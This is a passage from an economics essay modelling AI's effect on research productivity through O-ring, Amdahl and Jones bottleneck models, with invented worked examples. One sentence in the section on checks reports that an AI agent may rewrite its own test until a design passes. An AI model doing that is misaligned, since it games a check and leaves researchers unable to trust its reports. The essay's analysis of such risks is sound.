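The best workers should then do the late stages, where skill is worth more because a mistake destroys all the earlier work on the piece. Suppose a product has two stages, each attempt at a stage takes a day, and there is a strong worker with q = 0.9 and an ordinary one with q = 0.6. If the ordinary worker goes first, 100 attempts produce 60 usable pieces, and the strong worker turns these into 54 finished products in 60 days. If the strong worker goes first, 100 attempts produce 90 usable pieces, and the ordinary worker turns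 these into the same 54 finished products in 90 days. Putting the strong worker first therefore uses 40 more days of the strong worker's time and saves only 10 days of the ordinary worker's.

This argument depends on mistakes being caught between stages. If neither worker could recognise a spoiled piece, both would work on all 100, and the order would make no difference. In research, some mistakes show up quickly, such as a failed calibration that stops an experiment on the first day, but others stay hidden. If the question in the invented project was bad and nobody noticed until the end, the team would have spent the other 90 of its 100 weeks on work that could not succeed. Under the model, such a team has no reason to save its best people for the last stages.

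### Better questions, careless analysis

In the invented example, 23 projects in 100 end in a sound result. Suppose an AI system helps the team choose questions and raises the quality of that stage from 0.5 to 0.8. The number of sound results rises by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, to 36 in 100, even though choosing the question takes only a tenth of the project's time and no stage has become faster.

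Suppose instead that the team hands its analysis to a fast but error-prone system, and the quality of analysis falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The project's sound results fall by a third, to 15 in 100. If both changes happen together, the team gets 24 sound results in 100, hardly more than it started with. A survey covering only whether AI had helped with questions or saved time on analysis would record two improvements.

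Quality is harder to measure than time. A laboratory knows how long its analysis takes, but it may learn that the analysis was wrong only years later, if another group repeats the work. A drop in quality from 0.9 to 0.6 might therefore go unnoticed, while the time saved is obvious immediately. Neither figure comes from a real AI system.

### Automation and freed time

In Kremer's model, each worker does one task and has a fixed skill. Gans and Goldfarb study a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the *focus* mechanism. Its most useful consequence for understanding research is that automating one task changes the benefit of automating another.

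The economist Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model in a simple form. A worker with h hours and n tasks spends h/n hours on each, and the quality of each task is a × h/n, where a measures the worker's productivity. The value of the job is the product of these qualities. If machines take over k tasks and perform each with quality m, the worker has h/(n − k) hours for each task that remains, and output becomes

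m^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Output rises if this exceeds (a × h/n)^n. It certainly rises if the machine is at least as good as the worker was, and it can rise even if the machine is worse, because the worker does the other tasks better.

Suppose a researcher has a 40-hour week to spend on four tasks, and each hour spent on a task raises its quality by 0.05, up to Kremer's maximum of 1. Ten hours on each task gives a quality of 0.5, so the value of the week's work is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, compared with 1 for a perfect week. An AI tool can take over any of the tasks with a quality of 0.8.

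| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Researcher's quality | Value of the whole | Added by the last tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.063 | n/a |
| 1 | 13.3 | 0.67 | 0.237 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.403 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.512 | −0.128 |

The second tool adds more than twice as much as the first. If each tool costs 0.25, automating one task loses money, but automating two is profitable because the pair adds 0.578 and costs 0.50. A third tool makes the result worse. The researcher can already do the remaining two tasks perfectly, so the tool replaces perfect work with work of quality 0.8 and frees hours that have no use.

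Adoption can therefore jump even when tools improve smoothly. At a cost of 0.25 each, one tool is never worth its cost in this example, however good it is, but a pair is once their quality passes 0.75. A laboratory following this rule would use no tools at a quality of 0.74 and two at 0.76. Someone testing one tool at a time would conclude in both cases that automation was not worth the money. A trial of a single AI tool can underestimate what a set of them would do.

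In the example, automating one task with a free tool would raise the value of the whole as long as the tool's quality was above 0.21, less than half the researcher's own 0.5. This threshold assumes that quality rises in proportion to time. If quality rose with the square root of time, the two tools would raise the value to 0.32 instead of 0.64, and they would be worth buying only if each cost less than about 0.13. If extra time did not improve quality, the two tools would raise the value only to 0.16, and a tool no better than the researcher would add nothing.

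### From jobs to research

Gans and Goldfarb study how automation affects jobs and wages, and many of their model's implications concern employers. A research project is most like a job in their model when one person does most of the stages, as many doctoral students do. In a large collaboration, a statistician whose work a machine takes over has free hours but may not know how to run the experiment. In that case, the freed time helps the project only if the group can retrain people or hire different ones.

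Something like this reallocation happened after AlphaFold appeared. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cavalli in which specialist laboratories hired more biologists to validate and interpret its predictions. Labour moved towards the stages AlphaFold did not perform, as the focus mechanism predicts. The finding about hiring does not establish that validation improved.

Extra time must also be able to improve quality. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer has to sort routine scans and can spend longer on difficult diagnoses. A researcher with extra time can likewise recheck an experimental protocol or read more before choosing a question. But extra time will not make a mouse a better model of a human disease, so focus adds little if the mouse model is the weakest part of the project.

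Suppose that one researcher does the whole invented project, and that AI takes over analysis and write-up at the same quality as before, which frees 30 weeks. The researcher spends them on the question and the design, raising the quality of the question from 0.5 to 0.6 and of the design from 0.8 to 0.9. The project still takes 100 weeks, but the chance of a sound result rises by a factor of 1.35, from 23 in 100 to 31 in 100. This gain would disappear if the quality of the AI's analysis fell to 0.67. It also depends entirely on how much 30 extra weeks would improve the question and the design, and the improvements used here are guesses.

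People may also spend the saved time elsewhere. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to save time on documentation and debugging, then spends it refining a tool they enjoy working on. Scientists who adopt AI tools publish more papers, which suggests that some put the saved time into additional projects instead of doing each one more carefully. The focus mechanism would then raise the quality of individual projects less than the model predicts.

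*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper, gives a further reason to expect small gains from the first few tools. It assumes that performing one task makes a worker better at related ones. When machines can do only a few tasks in a connected group, workers keep doing some of those tasks themselves to maintain their skill at the rest, so output hardly changes. Automating the remainder of the group adds more. A researcher who never cleans a data set may miss the oddities that would have suggested a different analysis, and might sensibly keep doing the cleaning until AI can also do the analysis. Gans and Goldfarb make the same prediction for a different reason, but this mechanism complicates their account. If a task teaches a skill that the worker needs elsewhere, automating it can lower the quality of the remaining work even as it frees time for it.

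### A model of research that multiplies

Ryu, in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, describes the research model of Agrawal and colleagues as a product of four stage productivities, and infers that the weakest stage constrains the whole. The description is correct. In their paper, the number of successful designs per scientist in each period is

(chance of finding a question) × (chance of finding an idea) × (chance that a tested design succeeds) × (tests per scientist)

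Only the first three factors resemble stage quality, because they are probabilities and cannot exceed 1. The number of tests a scientist performs is a speed and has no upper limit. The model therefore multiplies quality by speed and is not a pure case of O-ring production.

The chance of finding an idea depends on how much is already known. A team with ten existing ideas could combine them in 1,023 ways, and every added idea doubles that number. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the team can search only about seven of these combinations, and that the number it can search grows in proportion to the stock of ideas. This assumption keeps growth in the model steady; without it, growth would explode. The product is also an approximation that works when ideas are rare. If better search doubled the yield from each combination, a 5% chance of finding an idea would rise to almost 10%, but a 50% chance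 would rise only to 75%.

The multiplication comes from how the model sets the size of a team. Suppose a team finds a question in half of all periods and an idea for one question in ten, so that it needs a successful design 0.05 times per period. If one design in 20 passes its test, a success takes 20 tests on average. If each scientist can perform two tests per period, the team needs ten scientists to run them in one period, and it produces 0.005 successes per scientist. If AI doubles the share of designs that pass, the team needs only ten tests and five scientists, so successes per scientist double. But the team still succeeds 0.05 times per period, because it finds questions and ideas no more often. Total discoveries increase only if the other five scientists form a new team that can find its own questions and ideas.

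A very low factor drags the product down, and Agrawal and colleagues note that a bottleneck at any stage can reduce productivity. But Ryu is wrong to infer that slow testing limits what AlphaFold's improvement to the design stage can add. In a product, doubling the productivity of design doubles the total however slow testing is, because slow testing lowers the total by the same proportion before and after the change. Slow testing could cap the gain only if the bottleneck parameter θ were below 0, as in Amdahl's law.

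The modest effects that Hill and Stein measured for AlphaFold fit a cap on gains better than a large gain passing through in full. They do not rule out a model in which the qualities of the stages multiply, because a protein's shape is only one part of designing a drug. AlphaFold may have removed nearly all the work of finding shapes while improving the design stage as a whole by much less.

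## What the two models say about the same project

Amdahl's law gives the time a project takes, and the O-ring model gives the chance that it ends in a sound result. Dividing the chance by the time gives the yield rate, which combines the two models in one measure. The yield rate also depends on how long a team keeps working on a project that has already gone wrong, which neither model covers.

### Two formulas for the yield rate

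Suppose that a team finishes every project it starts and learns only at the end which results are sound. Stage i takes time tᵢ and has quality qᵢ. If the team runs N projects, they take N × (t₁ + … + tₙ) in total, and N × (q₁ × … × qₙ) of them succeed. Dividing the successes by the time removes N:

yield rate = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

This is a case of the renewal-reward theorem, which *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses to model how researchers divide their time. Over many projects, the rate of return is the average benefit per project divided by the average time per project. The theorem holds whether a researcher finishes one project before starting the next or switches between several.

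The invented project takes 100 weeks and succeeds with probability 0.227, so the team gets one sound result every 441 weeks on average. The rate of sound results is the probability of success divided by the project's duration. Because quality affects only the probability and time only the duration, any overall gain in this rate is the O-ring gain multiplied by the Amdahl speedup.

Now suppose that the team recognises each failure at the end of the stage where it happens, drops the project and starts another. Every project goes through the first stage, but only a share q₁ reaches the second and only q₁ × q₂ reaches the third. The number of successes stays the same, while the average time per project falls:

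yield rate = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) / (t₁ + q₁t₂ + q₁q₂t₃ + … + q₁q₂…qₙ₋₁tₙ)

This formula applies only when each stage either succeeds or fails outright. If a stage always leaves the product with 95% of its value, nobody has a reason to stop the project early. Kremer imposes the same restriction in his sequential version of the O-ring model.

| Stage | Weeks | Quality | Chance of reaching it | Expected weeks per project | Weeks per sound result |
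|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 44.1 |
| Design | 10 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 22.0 |
| Experiment | 50 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 20 | 88.2 |
| Analysis | 20 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 5.6 | 24.7 |
| Write-up and checking | 10 | 0.9 | 0.252 | 2.52 | 11.1 |
| Whole project | 100 | 0.227 | | 43.12 | 190.1 |

The yield rate is 0.2268/43.12, or 0.526 sound results per 100 weeks. Catching failures as soon as they occur multiplies this rate by 2.32, even though no stage is faster or better.

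The last column is a stage's time divided by its own quality and by the quality of every later stage. An experiment leads to a sound result with probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567, so each sound result takes 1.76 experiments on average, or 88 weeks. Raising the quality of a stage therefore saves time only on that stage and the ones before it. Better questions save some of the 44 weeks spent choosing questions, while better experiments save time on questions, designs and experiments.

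Early stopping also changes the weights to use in Amdahl's law. Choosing questions takes 10% of the time spent on a finished project but 23% of the team's total time, because the team does it for every project, including the ones it soon abandons. A survey that covers only successful projects, like the one by Hebenstreit and colleagues, will understate the share of time spent on the early stages.

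### Four changes to the invented project

The next table shows four changes to the project. The expected weeks are the sum of each stage's time multiplied by the chance of reaching that stage.

| Change | Chance of a sound result | Gain if the team finishes every project | Expected weeks if it catches failures at once | Sound results per 100 weeks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.227 | 1.00 | 10 + 5 + 20 + 5.6 + 2.52 = 43.12 | 0.526 | 1.00 |
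| All stages except the experiment ten times faster | 0.227 | 1.82 | 1 + 0.5 + 20 + 0.56 + 0.25 = 22.31 | 1.016 | 1.93 |
| The same, with analysis quality cut from 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.151 | 1.21 | 1 + 0.5 + 20 + 0.56 + 0.17 = 22.23 | 0.680 | 1.29 |
| Question quality raised from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.363 | 1.60 | 10 + 8 + 32 + 8.96 + 4.03 = 62.99 | 0.576 | 1.10 |
| Experiment quality raised from 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.292 | 1.29 | 10 + 5 + 20 + 7.2 + 3.24 = 45.44 | 0.642 | 1.22 |

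The two gain columns differ most for better questions. If the team always recognises a bad question at once, each one takes only ten weeks, so having fewer of them saves little time. With fewer bad questions, more projects reach the long stages, and the average project takes longer.

That assumption is generous to the team, because a bad question may not be detectable until the experiment is over. If only the experiment exposes a bad question, but the team still catches bad designs and failed analyses at once, it runs an experiment on 80 projects in 100 instead of 40.

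| Question quality | Chance of a sound result | Expected weeks | Sound results per 100 weeks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.227 | 10 + 10 + 40 + 5.6 + 2.52 = 68.12 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.363 | 10 + 10 + 40 + 8.96 + 4.03 = 72.99 | 0.497 | 1.49 |

Better questions now give a gain of a factor of 1.49 instead of 1.10. A way to spot bad questions at once would give slightly more, a factor of 1.58, by raising the yield rate from 0.333 to 0.526. Doing both gives 1.73, much less than 1.49 × 1.58 = 2.35, because better questions leave fewer bad ones to spot.

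### A fast but careless tool

Suppose a tool makes the analysis ten times faster but cuts its quality from 0.9 to 0.6, and nothing else changes. By Amdahl's law, the project speeds up by a factor of 1.22. By the O-ring model, it loses a third of its sound results. The two effects together lower the yield rate by 19% if the team finishes every project and by 23% if it stops each project as soon as it fails. The loss is larger with early stopping because only 28 projects in 100 reach the analysis, so a faster analysis saves less time. To break even, the analysis would need a quality of 0.74 in the first case and 0.79 in the second.

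A team can easily miss this loss when it adopts other tools at the same time. With early stopping, speeding up the four stages raises the yield rate by 29% even though the analysis is careless. Keeping the slow, accurate analysis and speeding up only the other three stages would have raised it by 58%.

The yield rate also gives unsound results a value of zero, though they may do harm. If the team finishes every project, the four fast stages with careless analysis produce 21% more sound results per year and twice as many unsound ones, which raises the number of unsound results for every sound one from 3.4 to 5.6. Readers may struggle to tell the sound results from the unsound ones. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models speed up manuscript writing while complex language, a traditional sign of quality, becomes an unreliable guide to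 merit.

### Gains that compound and gains that do not

When the team finishes every project, gains in speed and quality multiply, whichever stages they occur at. Making four stages ten times faster raises output by a factor of 1.82 and better questions raise it by 1.60, so together they give 1.82 × 1.60 = 2.91. With early stopping, the same two changes give 1.97, hardly more than the 1.93 from speed alone. Better questions add little in that case because the team spots a bad question immediately and needs only a week to choose another.

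By contrast, the gain from a better experiment rises from a factor of 1.22 when nothing else changes to 1.27 after the other four stages have become faster, because experiments then take 90% of the team's time and fewer of them are wasted.

The quality of one stage can also change the value of speed at another. With early stopping, a tenfold faster experiment multiplies the yield rate by 1.84 if the quality of questions is 0.8, by 1.72 if it is 0.5 and by 1.45 if it is 0.2. A team with poor questions drops most of its projects before the experiment, so it has less experimental time to save. If the team finishes every project, the faster experiment multiplies the yield rate by 1.82 regardless of the quality of questions. So a poor stage reduces the proportional gain from help at another stage only if the team can see that the poor stage has failed.

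### Where to spend the next dollar

The table below shows the gain from halving the time a stage takes, or from halving the gap between its quality and 1. It leaves out prices, so it ranks the options only if they cost the same.

| Stage | Half the time, every project finished | Half the time, failures caught at once | Half the shortfall, every project finished | Half the shortfall, failures caught at once |
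|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.50 | 1.08 |
| Design | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.04 |
| Experiment | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.17 |
| Analysis | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Write-up and checking | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

If the team finishes every project, it should spend the money on better questions. If it catches failures immediately, it should spend the money on a faster experiment, and better questions rank fourth. Amdahl's advice to work on the longest stage does well in both cases, while the O-ring advice to improve the weakest stage works only if that stage's failures stay hidden. When only the experiment exposes bad questions, halving the experiment's time and halving the shortfall in question quality have the same value, 1.42.

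Which of these answers applies to a field depends on when researchers discover failures, whether AI changes the speed of a stage or its quality, and whether a team can repeat a failed attempt without spending much time or money.

### When researchers discover failures

Some failures are found late because only an expensive stage can reveal them. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a drug can be safe and well absorbed but act on a protein that has little to do with the disease, and developers first test that link properly in phase 2 trials. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that in AI research it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm made a model better.

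Teams can sometimes detect failures earlier by adding checks. *Barbarians at the Gate* describes how computer systems researchers may build a simulator even when they have a working system to test on. In the invented project, a team that checks its work after each of the first four stages makes an average of 2.18 checks per project and saves 57 weeks, not counting the time spent on the checks. If the checks catch every failure, they save time overall as long as each takes less than 26 weeks.

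AI may not make checks that reliable. Wang warns that several AI systems may share training data or the same mistaken specification, so having more of them check a design adds less confidence than independent checks would. An AI agent may also rewrite its own test until the design passes.

*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) reports that smaller steps with checks seemed to help. In an early version of this system, which uses AI to run whole research projects, a single request to a language model covered searching the literature, screening it and extracting its contents. The output was poor and did more damage at later stages. The developers moved from 12 stages to 23, each with its own acceptance criteria. They also tried more than 30, but the system then spent too much effort rebuilding the context it needed at each stage. This is the developers' account of their design choices, and it does not report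 the quality of each stage.

Late checking can also save time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats AI attempts as free and counts only the time a person spends on prompting and checking. If one attempt takes a person time t and the whole chain of steps succeeds with probability q₁ × … × qₙ, each success takes t / (q₁ × … × qₙ) on average. This is the reciprocal of the formula for finishing every project.

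In an invented example, AI succeeds at three consecutive steps with probabilities 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9. Checking each step separately would take a lot of a worker's time, so the quickest plan for the worker is to let AI attempt all three and check only the final result. This takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if the worker does the first two steps by hand. The AI needs about four attempts, which is acceptable only because nothing is lost when an attempt fails, so the argument does not hold for a chain that contains a 50-week experiment.

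### Whether AI changes speed or quality

Both formulas treat a stage's time and quality as separate numbers, but researchers can trade one for the other by choosing how long to spend on a stage. Duede and colleagues study AI that saves time without adding errors, and find that it still changes the quality of the finished work. In their model, a researcher first spends a fixed time discovering how valuable a project could be, then drops it or develops it. Development includes required work, such as formatting and submission, and discretionary work, such as follow-up experiments. The researcher should stop improving a paper when another week on it would add less value than an average week of research.

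Anything that makes research faster raises the value of an average week. If AI speeds up discovery or required work, researchers therefore spend less time improving each paper. Faster discovery also makes them choosier about which projects to develop, while faster required work leads them to publish weaker projects. Finished projects become more thorough only if AI speeds up the optional work of improving them.

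The same thing can happen in the invented project. Suppose that ten weeks of follow-up measurements would raise the quality of the analysis from 0.9 to 0.97, and that the team catches failures at once. At the original speeds, the follow-up raises the yield rate from 0.526 to 0.530 per 100 weeks, so it is barely worth doing. Once AI makes the other four stages ten times faster, the follow-up lowers the yield rate from 1.016 to 0.973, so the team would produce more sound results by skipping it. If AI also cuts the follow-up to one week, the follow-up raises the yield rate to 1.08 and is worth doing again.

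The evidence from real papers is stronger on speed than on quality. Agrawal and colleagues cite *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* for the finding that researchers who adopted language models posted between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the preprint server. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) repeats the worry that such gains reduce quality. It analyzes the vocabulary of about 2.5 million papers, but vocabulary cannot show whether their results are right.

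### Whether a team can repeat an attempt cheaply

In the early-stopping formula, a failed experiment sends the team back to choosing a question. If it can instead repeat the experiment on the same question and design, each stage costs tᵢ/qᵢ, its time multiplied by the average number of attempts. A sound result then takes

10/0.5 + 10/0.8 + 50/0.7 + 20/0.9 + 10/0.9 = 137 weeks

instead of 190, a gain of 1.39. This requires each new attempt to have the same chance of success as the last. A team that repeats an experiment with the same faulty instrument gains nothing.

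The time a retry takes also depends on how much of the earlier verification still applies. Wang extends the made-up chip-design example in which speeding up one step 20-fold gave an overall speedup of only 1.235. A change takes 20 units of time to write, 10 to review and 70 to verify. If engineers wrote it 20 times faster and spent 4 units on record-keeping to show that three quarters of the old verification still applied, the overall speedup would be 3.08. But some small edits alter the layout of the whole chip, and the engineers then have to verify everything again.

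Attempts that are quick to produce can also pile up waiting for a slow test. Suppose AI proposes 20 designs a week, and the laboratory has four machines that run five days a week and take two days to test each design. The laboratory can test only ten designs a week, so the team has to discard half the proposals untested or let the queue keep growing. Discarding them at random would make the extra proposals useless, so the team needs a quick way to pick out the designs that are more likely to pass.

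## The view that the strength of bottlenecks must be measured

Amdahl's law adds up the times of a project's stages and the O-ring model multiplies their qualities, so both fix in advance how the stages combine. Jones instead treats the strength of bottlenecks as a parameter, θ, to estimate separately for each field, because a weak stage may hold back cancer research more than it holds back software design. His model also needs the share of research tasks that machines perform and how productive they are at those tasks. Anyone who forecasts AI's effect on a field assumes values for all three, even without stating them.

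### A budget and a list of tasks

Jones starts from some outcome Z that research improves. It can be as narrow as survival with one heart condition or as broad as the productivity of the whole economy. The rate at which Z improves is

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (generalised mean of the amounts of every research task done, with exponent θ)

The constant ζ sets the scale. The exponent φ is above 0 if past progress makes the next advance easier and below 0 if it makes it harder. Jones's results have ceilings on progress because he assumes that θ is below 0. If θ were 0 or above, the mean would grow without limit if some of its inputs did.

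In the model, people can do every task, while machines can do only a fraction γ of them, called the automation share. Machines include telescopes, centrifuges and statistical software as well as AI. A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more of it per dollar than a person would. The laboratory then divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

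Suppose a laboratory has $100 to spend on two equally important tasks, and θ is −1. A machine does the analysis at $1 per unit, and people run the experiments at $4 per unit. The laboratory does best by spending in proportion to the square root of each task's unit cost, so it spends $33 on analysis and $67 on experiments. This buys 33.3 units of analysis and 16.7 units of experiments, with a harmonic mean of 22.2. An even split would buy 50 units of analysis and 12.5 of experiments, with a harmonic mean of 20. The best split matches Jones's main case, in which machines perform half of the tasks and account for a third of the spending.

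### The gain from unlimited machine productivity

If the machine becomes so productive that analysis costs nothing, the laboratory spends the whole $100 on experiments and buys 25 units. The harmonic mean of 25 and an unlimited amount of analysis is 50, so progress is 2.25 times as fast as before.

The same calculation works for any budget. If u is the share of the original budget that went to tasks the machines have not improved, then unlimited productivity at all the other tasks multiplies the rate of progress by

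ceiling = (1/u)^(1 − 1/θ)

With θ at −1, the exponent is 2. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so u is 2/3 and the ceiling is 1.5², or 2.25. Jones thinks this ceiling may be too high, because much of the other third pays for buildings, materials and equipment such as particle accelerators. If AI performs only half of the non-labour tasks, u rises to 5/6 and the ceiling falls to 1.2², or 1.44. Hall's (2025) published comment on the paper examines how to measure these spending shares.

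Most of the gain from more productive machines comes early. When machines take a third of a laboratory's budget, doubling their productivity speeds up progress by 23%. Once machines are 100 times as productive as at the start, laboratories spend less than 5% of their budgets on them, and another doubling adds less than 3%.

All these multiples describe the initial jump in the rate of progress. Over a longer period, the gain depends on φ. For outcomes that grow exponentially, such as income per person, the effect of a burst of AI capability fades if φ is below 1. Jones cites evidence that φ is below 1 both for economic growth and for Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

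### More tasks or better machines

AI can also take over tasks that people do now. The table applies Jones's formula to his main case, in which θ is −1, a third of spending goes to machines and half of all tasks are already automated. Each entry is the factor by which the rate of progress rises.

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as now | 10 times | 100 times | Without limit |
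|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no ceiling |

The ceilings in the last column follow the same rule as before. If machines take over 90% of the human tasks, the remaining 10% originally took up a tenth of two thirds of the budget, so u is 1/15 and the ceiling is 15², or 225. If machines take over only 25%, u is 1/2 and the ceiling is 4.

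Once machines are much better than people at the tasks they do, spreading them to more tasks is worth more than improving them further, because a task that stays with people keeps its old cost however good the machines are at everything else. If machines are 100 times as productive as now and have taken over a quarter of the human tasks, the gain is 3.4. Unlimited productivity would raise that to 4, while extending the same machines to 90% of the human tasks would raise it to 59.

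Automating more tasks has little effect if the machines are poor. Automating every task at today's machine productivity gives only 2.25, and even that depends on machines already being four times as cost-effective as people, as in the $100 budget example. If machines were only just worth adopting, full automation would add nothing.

Jones uses the model to test claims about *transformative AI*, which he defines as AI that raises the rate of progress tenfold, roughly what the industrial revolution did for economic growth. With θ at −1, a tenfold gain requires AI to take over about half of the human research tasks, however productive the machines are. If AI takes over 60% of the tasks, the machines must be about 100 times as productive as now, and at 80% they must be about 10 times as productive. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter",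 with millions of AI researchers working at 10 to 100 times human speed. According to the model, they could not speed up progress tenfold in a field where more than half of the human tasks have to happen outside a computer.

Jones therefore expects very large gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. Jones (2026) repeated in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, that AI may have its biggest effects where the whole job happens on a computer. The recent run of AI results in mathematics fits that expectation.

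The table assumes a fixed list of tasks. Jones reports an objection from Hall based on particle physics, where computers transformed several central tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. New tools can create new human tasks, such as deciding which of a huge number of collisions to study. If they do, the automation share rises more slowly than the machines' abilities suggest, and a forecast that bases γ on a list of today's tasks will be too high.

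Gains far below tenfold would still matter. Total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that comes from better methods rather than more labour or equipment, has grown by about 1.8% a year. If AI increased that rate 1.44-fold, the lower of the two ceilings for machines alone, it would reach about 2.6%, and living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's level.

### Where Amdahl's law and the O-ring model fit

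Amdahl's law, written as a harmonic mean of speeds, has θ at −1, the same value as Jones's main case. But when a third of the work becomes instant, Amdahl's formula gives a maximum gain of only 1.5, while Jones's model gives 2.25. The difference comes from moving the money saved on analysis to experiments. If the laboratory with $100 kept spending $67 on experiments after analysis became free, it would still have 16.7 units of experiments. Their harmonic mean with unlimited analysis would be 33.3, a gain of 1.5. Moving the other $33 to experiments would multiply output by another 1.5, for a total gain of 2.25.

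In the 2026 talk, Jones used the version without the second step. In that version, making half of the research tasks infinitely productive only doubles the rate of progress, which Jones summarized as "Bottlenecks kill infinities." If half the budget had been going to those tasks and the laboratory could move it to the rest, the rate could at most quadruple.

Amdahl's answer also comes out of the full model, at a different value of θ. If f is the share of spending on machines and λ is the factor by which their productivity rises, the gain is

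gain = (1 − f + f/λ^b)^(−1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1)

At θ = −1, b is one half. As θ falls towards minus infinity, subtracting 1 from it makes less and less difference, so b approaches 1 and the formula becomes

gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/λ)

This is Amdahl's formula with shares of spending in place of shares of time. If f is one third and λ grows without limit, the gain approaches 2.25 when θ = −1, 1.84 when θ = −2, 1.56 when θ = −10, and 1.5 as θ goes to −∞.

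When θ is minus infinity, the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, so extra analysis is worthless without extra experiments. The cost of one unit of progress is then the sum of the costs of its tasks, just as a project's duration is the sum of its stage times. At θ = −1, plentiful analysis partly makes up for scarce experiments. Amdahl's law therefore corresponds to θ = −1 when the formula averages the speeds of stages, and to minus infinity when it averages amounts of work and money can be moved between tasks. An estimate of θ means little unless the reader knows what was averaged.

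In the invented project, the four stages other than the experiment take half of the time, so Amdahl's ceiling for speeding them up is 2. Jones's formula, with time as the budget and θ at −1, gives a ceiling of 4. To reach 4, the team would have to spend all its time on experiments, which doubles their number, and use unlimited design and analysis to make each one twice as informative. If a tenth reanalysis of the same data adds nothing, the true ceiling is close to 2.

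The second step also requires that money can relieve the remaining bottleneck. Jones's model measures progress per dollar and has no term for elapsed time. A laboratory can hire more people to run experiments, but hiring them does not make a tumour grow faster. In fields where such waits limit progress, a ceiling calculated as if money can be shifted to the bottleneck will be too high.

O-ring production is close to the θ = 0 case. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), a paper on how a worker's output depends on skill at several tasks, a generalised mean of two skills becomes the square root of their product as θ approaches 0. Kremer's formula multiplies the stage qualities without taking a root, so raising each of five qualities by 10% raises output by 61%, whereas any generalised mean would rise by 10%. No value of θ can reproduce these increasing returns to quality, because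 θ describes only how far a good stage makes up for a bad one.

As a quick test for θ in a field, Jones suggests asking whether failure at one essential task ruins the whole result. If it does, θ is 0 or lower. But the test cannot distinguish 0 from −1 or −10, since a single input of zero reduces the mean to zero in all three cases. This matters because the formula has no ceiling at θ = 0 and a ceiling of 2.25 at −1.

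### The double bottleneck

A tenfold acceleration in one field would not accelerate the economy tenfold. Each line of research improves its own outcome, such as solar cells or cancer drugs, and the economy then combines those outcomes. Jones argues that the sectors that are hard to improve also come to dominate the total, because as a sector becomes more productive, its prices fall and it takes up a smaller share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Jones calls the overall result a *double bottleneck*, because averaging reduces the gains once inside each research process and again across the economy.

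Suppose two equally weighted sectors both start with a productivity of 1, and the economy combines them with a θ of −1. Research makes one sector 100 times as productive and the other 1.2 times. The combined productivity is then 2.4. If the fast sector had improved only tenfold, the combined productivity would have been 2.1.

Computing is a historical example. In the 2026 talk, Jones said that calculations per dollar rose by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while total factor productivity in the economy roughly tripled. People spend more on restaurant meals than on computers, partly because computers have become so cheap and restaurants work much as they did 50 years ago. Health may behave the same way, because a person depends on many organs. Curing one disease leaves the person exposed to others, so a large gain in longevity requires progress on many diseases.

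Other growth models agree that bottlenecks slow growth but disagree on whether they rule out explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, reviews a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which machines can take over producing both goods and ideas, yet growth still slows because the tasks left to labour improve slowly. It also describes a 2026 model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. That is compatible with Benjamin Jones's results, which have no ceiling once machines perform every task.

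### Estimating θ from research teams

Jones offers a second test that needs no new data. He argues that if some important research task has improved enormously and progress has not exploded, θ must be well below 0. Telescopes and microscopes enormously extended human sight, and regression software did the same for arithmetic, yet astronomers, biologists and economists still struggle with their central problems. The strength of this argument depends on the weight of the improved task. A billionfold gain at a task with 1% of the weight raises a geometric mean by only 23%, so slow progress after such a gain is no evidence against θ = 0. With 20% of the weight, the same gain would raise the geometric mean 63-fold, and slow progress would be strong evidence. The test also needs a measure of progress, and Jones admitted in the talk that it is hard to know what to use for economics.

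The direct way is to observe research with better and worse inputs and see what happens to the output. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, did this with 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents, using the members of a team as the inputs and citations as the output. They gave each person an index of individual citation impact, which represents how much that person's work is cited when they work alone. Their formula for a team's work is

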